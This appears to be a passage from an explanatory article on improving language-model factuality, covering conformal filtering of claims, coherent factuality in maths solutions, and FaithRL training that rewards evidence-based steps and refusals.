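|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| Google search queries | 75% | 90% | 25% |
| Competition mathematics | 75% | 90% | 10% |

These percentages count whole answers, so they are much harder to raise than FActScore, which counts individual claims. If a filtered biography has eight independent and equally reliable claims left, each must be 97% likely to be true for the whole biography to be correct 80% of the time.

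An answer that gives no facts about its subject also counts as flawless. After filtering, the biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera contained only an admission of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine. Filtering can also remove a warning that a name is ambiguous. GPT-4's answer about John Estes listed four men of that name and noted that it was unclear which was meant. The filter reduced this to a short biography of one of them, the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. The original would have been more useful to a reader who wanted the American football player of the same name.

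### An average over questions

The 90% is an average over all the questions in the pool. If four fifths of them concern famous people and 98% of those answers are flawless, only 58% of the answers about obscure people need to be flawless for the guarantee to hold. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With any one calibration set of 99 answers, the actual rate varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

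In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) generated biographies of 8,516 people, grouped them by how often readers viewed each person's Wikipedia page, and found that the original method's reliability varied with popularity. Their version replaces the single cut-off with one that depends on features of the question, such as page views. They fit it with quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of an average. The guarantee then holds within each group that the developers specify in advance. The new filter keeps more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. It still doesn't guarantee reliability for an individual question, because such a guarantee is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

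Their second change varies the promised reliability to keep more of the text. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across a set of medical questions, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims and usually did. The promised reliability ranged from 50% to 85%, and the share of answers without errors matched it well. They also learned a better way to combine four claim scores, which raised the share of claims kept under a fixed 90% guarantee from 24% to 39%.

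The variable guarantee gives one number for the whole answer. A reader who sees 63% beside the vaccine advice knows to be careful but can't tell whether to check the age limit or the interval between doses. Language models also supplied the truth labels in these experiments, so the guarantees cover only agreement with those labels.

Biographies were harder. Cherian and colleagues found that they probably couldn't guarantee a biography with no false claims at a probability above 50%, so their main biography tests allowed up to three. This standard counts all errors equally, so a biography can meet it with three wrong dates or with the chemist's main discovery wrong.

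### Empty answers and unfamiliar questions

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied conformal filtering to answers from open models that had reference material, such as the Wikipedia page of the person the question was about. Even then, strict guarantees often left answers with little or no content. The guarantee also failed to hold reliably when the questions differed from the calibration set or when the researchers added distracting material.

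One proposal is to report how many answers keep at least one claim, and how many of those are entirely true. Suppose a filter empties 60% of the answers and a quarter of the rest contain an error. The usual measure counts empty answers as correct, so it gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90%, although only 75% of the nonempty answers are free of errors. A third measure takes the answers that originally contained enough correct information to answer the question and checks how many still do after filtering, so a filter can't score well by deleting everything.

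In the same study, small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But this method needs a reference text, so it doesn't help a model that answers from memory.

### Keeping a claim only with its support

In mathematics, an answer can contain only true statements and still make no sense. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. The original filter removes the second calculation but keeps the step that sets "these" equal, so the reader can't follow that step.

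An answer is *coherently factual* if each claim follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph showing which claims depend on which others. The filter removes the riskiest claims, then any claims left without support. The calibration works as before, except that each cut-off must leave a coherent set of claims. In one version, a claim's estimated risk also takes into account the claims that depend on it, so it is lower when those claims appear reliable.

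On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% reliability while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% reliability while keeping nearly 90% of them. It removed much less text than in the biography results. But in the tests with a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter. The rest may still help a student who can finish the problem.

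A better test of usefulness is whether someone can build on the remaining steps. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to GPT and asked it to complete them. Without the filtered solutions, 28% of GPT's answers were wrong.

| Permitted error rate | Wrong after completing coherent steps | Wrong after completing steps from the original filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 11% | 17% |
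| 15% | 14% | 19% |

The gap is widest under the strictest setting, where the original filter removes the most claims and presumably breaks the most chains of reasoning.

The method's obvious weakness is its reliance on a dependency graph. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the dependencies may not be known in practice. This objection matters more for the method's usefulness than for its guarantee. If people check the filtered solutions directly, a bad graph makes the filter delete too much, but the calibration still holds. If they use the labels that require less work, which assume the graph is correct, a missing link can also make an incoherent solution look sound.

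Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried the method on biographies, but the graphs were nonsensical and contained circular dependencies between claims. They explain that the claims in a biography have no inherent order of dependence. That is true of the stated facts, since a person's birthplace doesn't depend on their university. But the chemist's ten claims all depend on the choice of person, which a biography seldom states as a claim, so it is usually missing from the graph. Developers could add "This is the chemist the user means" as the first claim and score it like the others.

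The definition of coherent factuality also doesn't require a claim to be relevant, as the Haber example shows. "Haber was born in Breslau" follows from accepted background knowledge, so it remains coherently factual even after the filter deletes the claim that he was the supervisor. In practice, GPT-4o often linked a claim to the mistaken one that had led to it, so the filter might remove the birthplace as well, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

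### Rewarding single steps in FaithRL

Conformal methods repair an answer after the model has written it. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to reason only from relevant evidence and to refuse when a step is missing. Its questions require several steps of reasoning and come with supplied documents. For some questions, the documents lack a necessary fact, so the right response is "I don't know". In two of the three test sets, the researchers created these cases by removing one of the necessary documents.

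The reward for the final answer depends on how often the model was right (x₀) and wrong (y₀) before training. On answerable questions, a correct response earns y₀, a wrong one loses x₀, and a refusal earns nothing. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore L = x₀/y₀ times the reward for a right one. With the starting rates reported for MuSiQue, the training dataset, L would be about 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the relative penalty is larger for the model that makes fewer errors.

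A checker then tests whether each reasoning step uses the required evidence. Training reinforces only the steps that do when a response did better than others to the same question, and discourages only the steps that don't when it did worse. A model that correctly identifies the supervisor but gets his birthplace wrong therefore isn't penalised for the first step. The checker also rejects true but irrelevant steps. If someone else supervised the chemist, a step giving Haber's birthplace would count as unsupported, because the evidence for the question wouldn't include Haber.

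The table shows percentages averaged over the three test sets. "Right" includes proper refusals. We calculated the needless refusals from the other two figures. GRPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning that here rewards only right responses.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: needless refusal | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
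| None | 62.3 | 30.4 | 7.3 | 67.8 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| R-Tuning | 62.3 | 12.0 | 25.7 | 63.2 | 16.9 | 19.9 |
| GRPO | 80.7 | 16.1 | 3.2 | 82.8 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TruthRL | 81.2 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 82.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| FaithRL | 84.3 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 82.4 | 7.3 | 10.3 |

FaithRL makes the fewest errors with both models. R-Tuning, which labels whole questions, cuts Llama's errors almost as much but makes it refuse about a quarter of the time when it shouldn't. For Qwen, part of FaithRL's advantage over GRPO comes from refusing more often.

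Most of the drop in errors came from the new reward for final answers rather than from rewarding single steps. When Gui and colleagues added only step-level credit to GRPO, Qwen's errors fell from 14.4% to 12.0%, but its correct responses also fell, from 82.8% to 77.8%. The new final-answer reward alone cut errors to 8.8%, with 79.8% correct. Adding step-level credit to that reward improved both figures, to 7.3% and 82.4%. Step-level credit seems to help once the penalty for wrong answers is large enough.

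FaithRL needs training questions with the evidence for each step already marked, so, like Mohammadi's pilot, it doesn't test whether a model detects gaps in its own memory. It offers no statistical guarantee. Although it credits steps separately during training, the user gets either an answer or a refusal.

### When to refuse the whole question

For these two-step questions, the model is right to withhold a final answer. If it can't identify the chemist's supervisor, it can't say where the supervisor was born. It can still state what is missing ("I don't know who her supervisor was"). HALT cuts off answers in mathematics and code at the first error for the same reason.

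A biography justifies a complete refusal when the model doesn't know which person the user means. Let r be the probability that it has the right person, and c the probability that a claim is true if it does. If the claim is false of anyone else, it is worth including only when

r × c > L/(1 + L).

With c = 0.98 and L = 3, the ten claims clear the cut-off only if r is above about 0.77. Below that, the per-part rule withholds all ten, which amounts to a refusal. The rule fails if the model rates each claim on the assumption that it has identified the right person. It would then give every claim 0.98 and state all ten, even if it had chosen between two chemists at random.

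When a question could refer to either of two chemists, asking which one the user means, or giving two short biographies under separate headings, is often better than refusing to answer. If the model is sure which chemist is meant and lacks only her supervisor's name, it should leave out his birthplace and anything else that depends on who he was. It can still include her university, her discovery and the year she died, because these don't depend on him.
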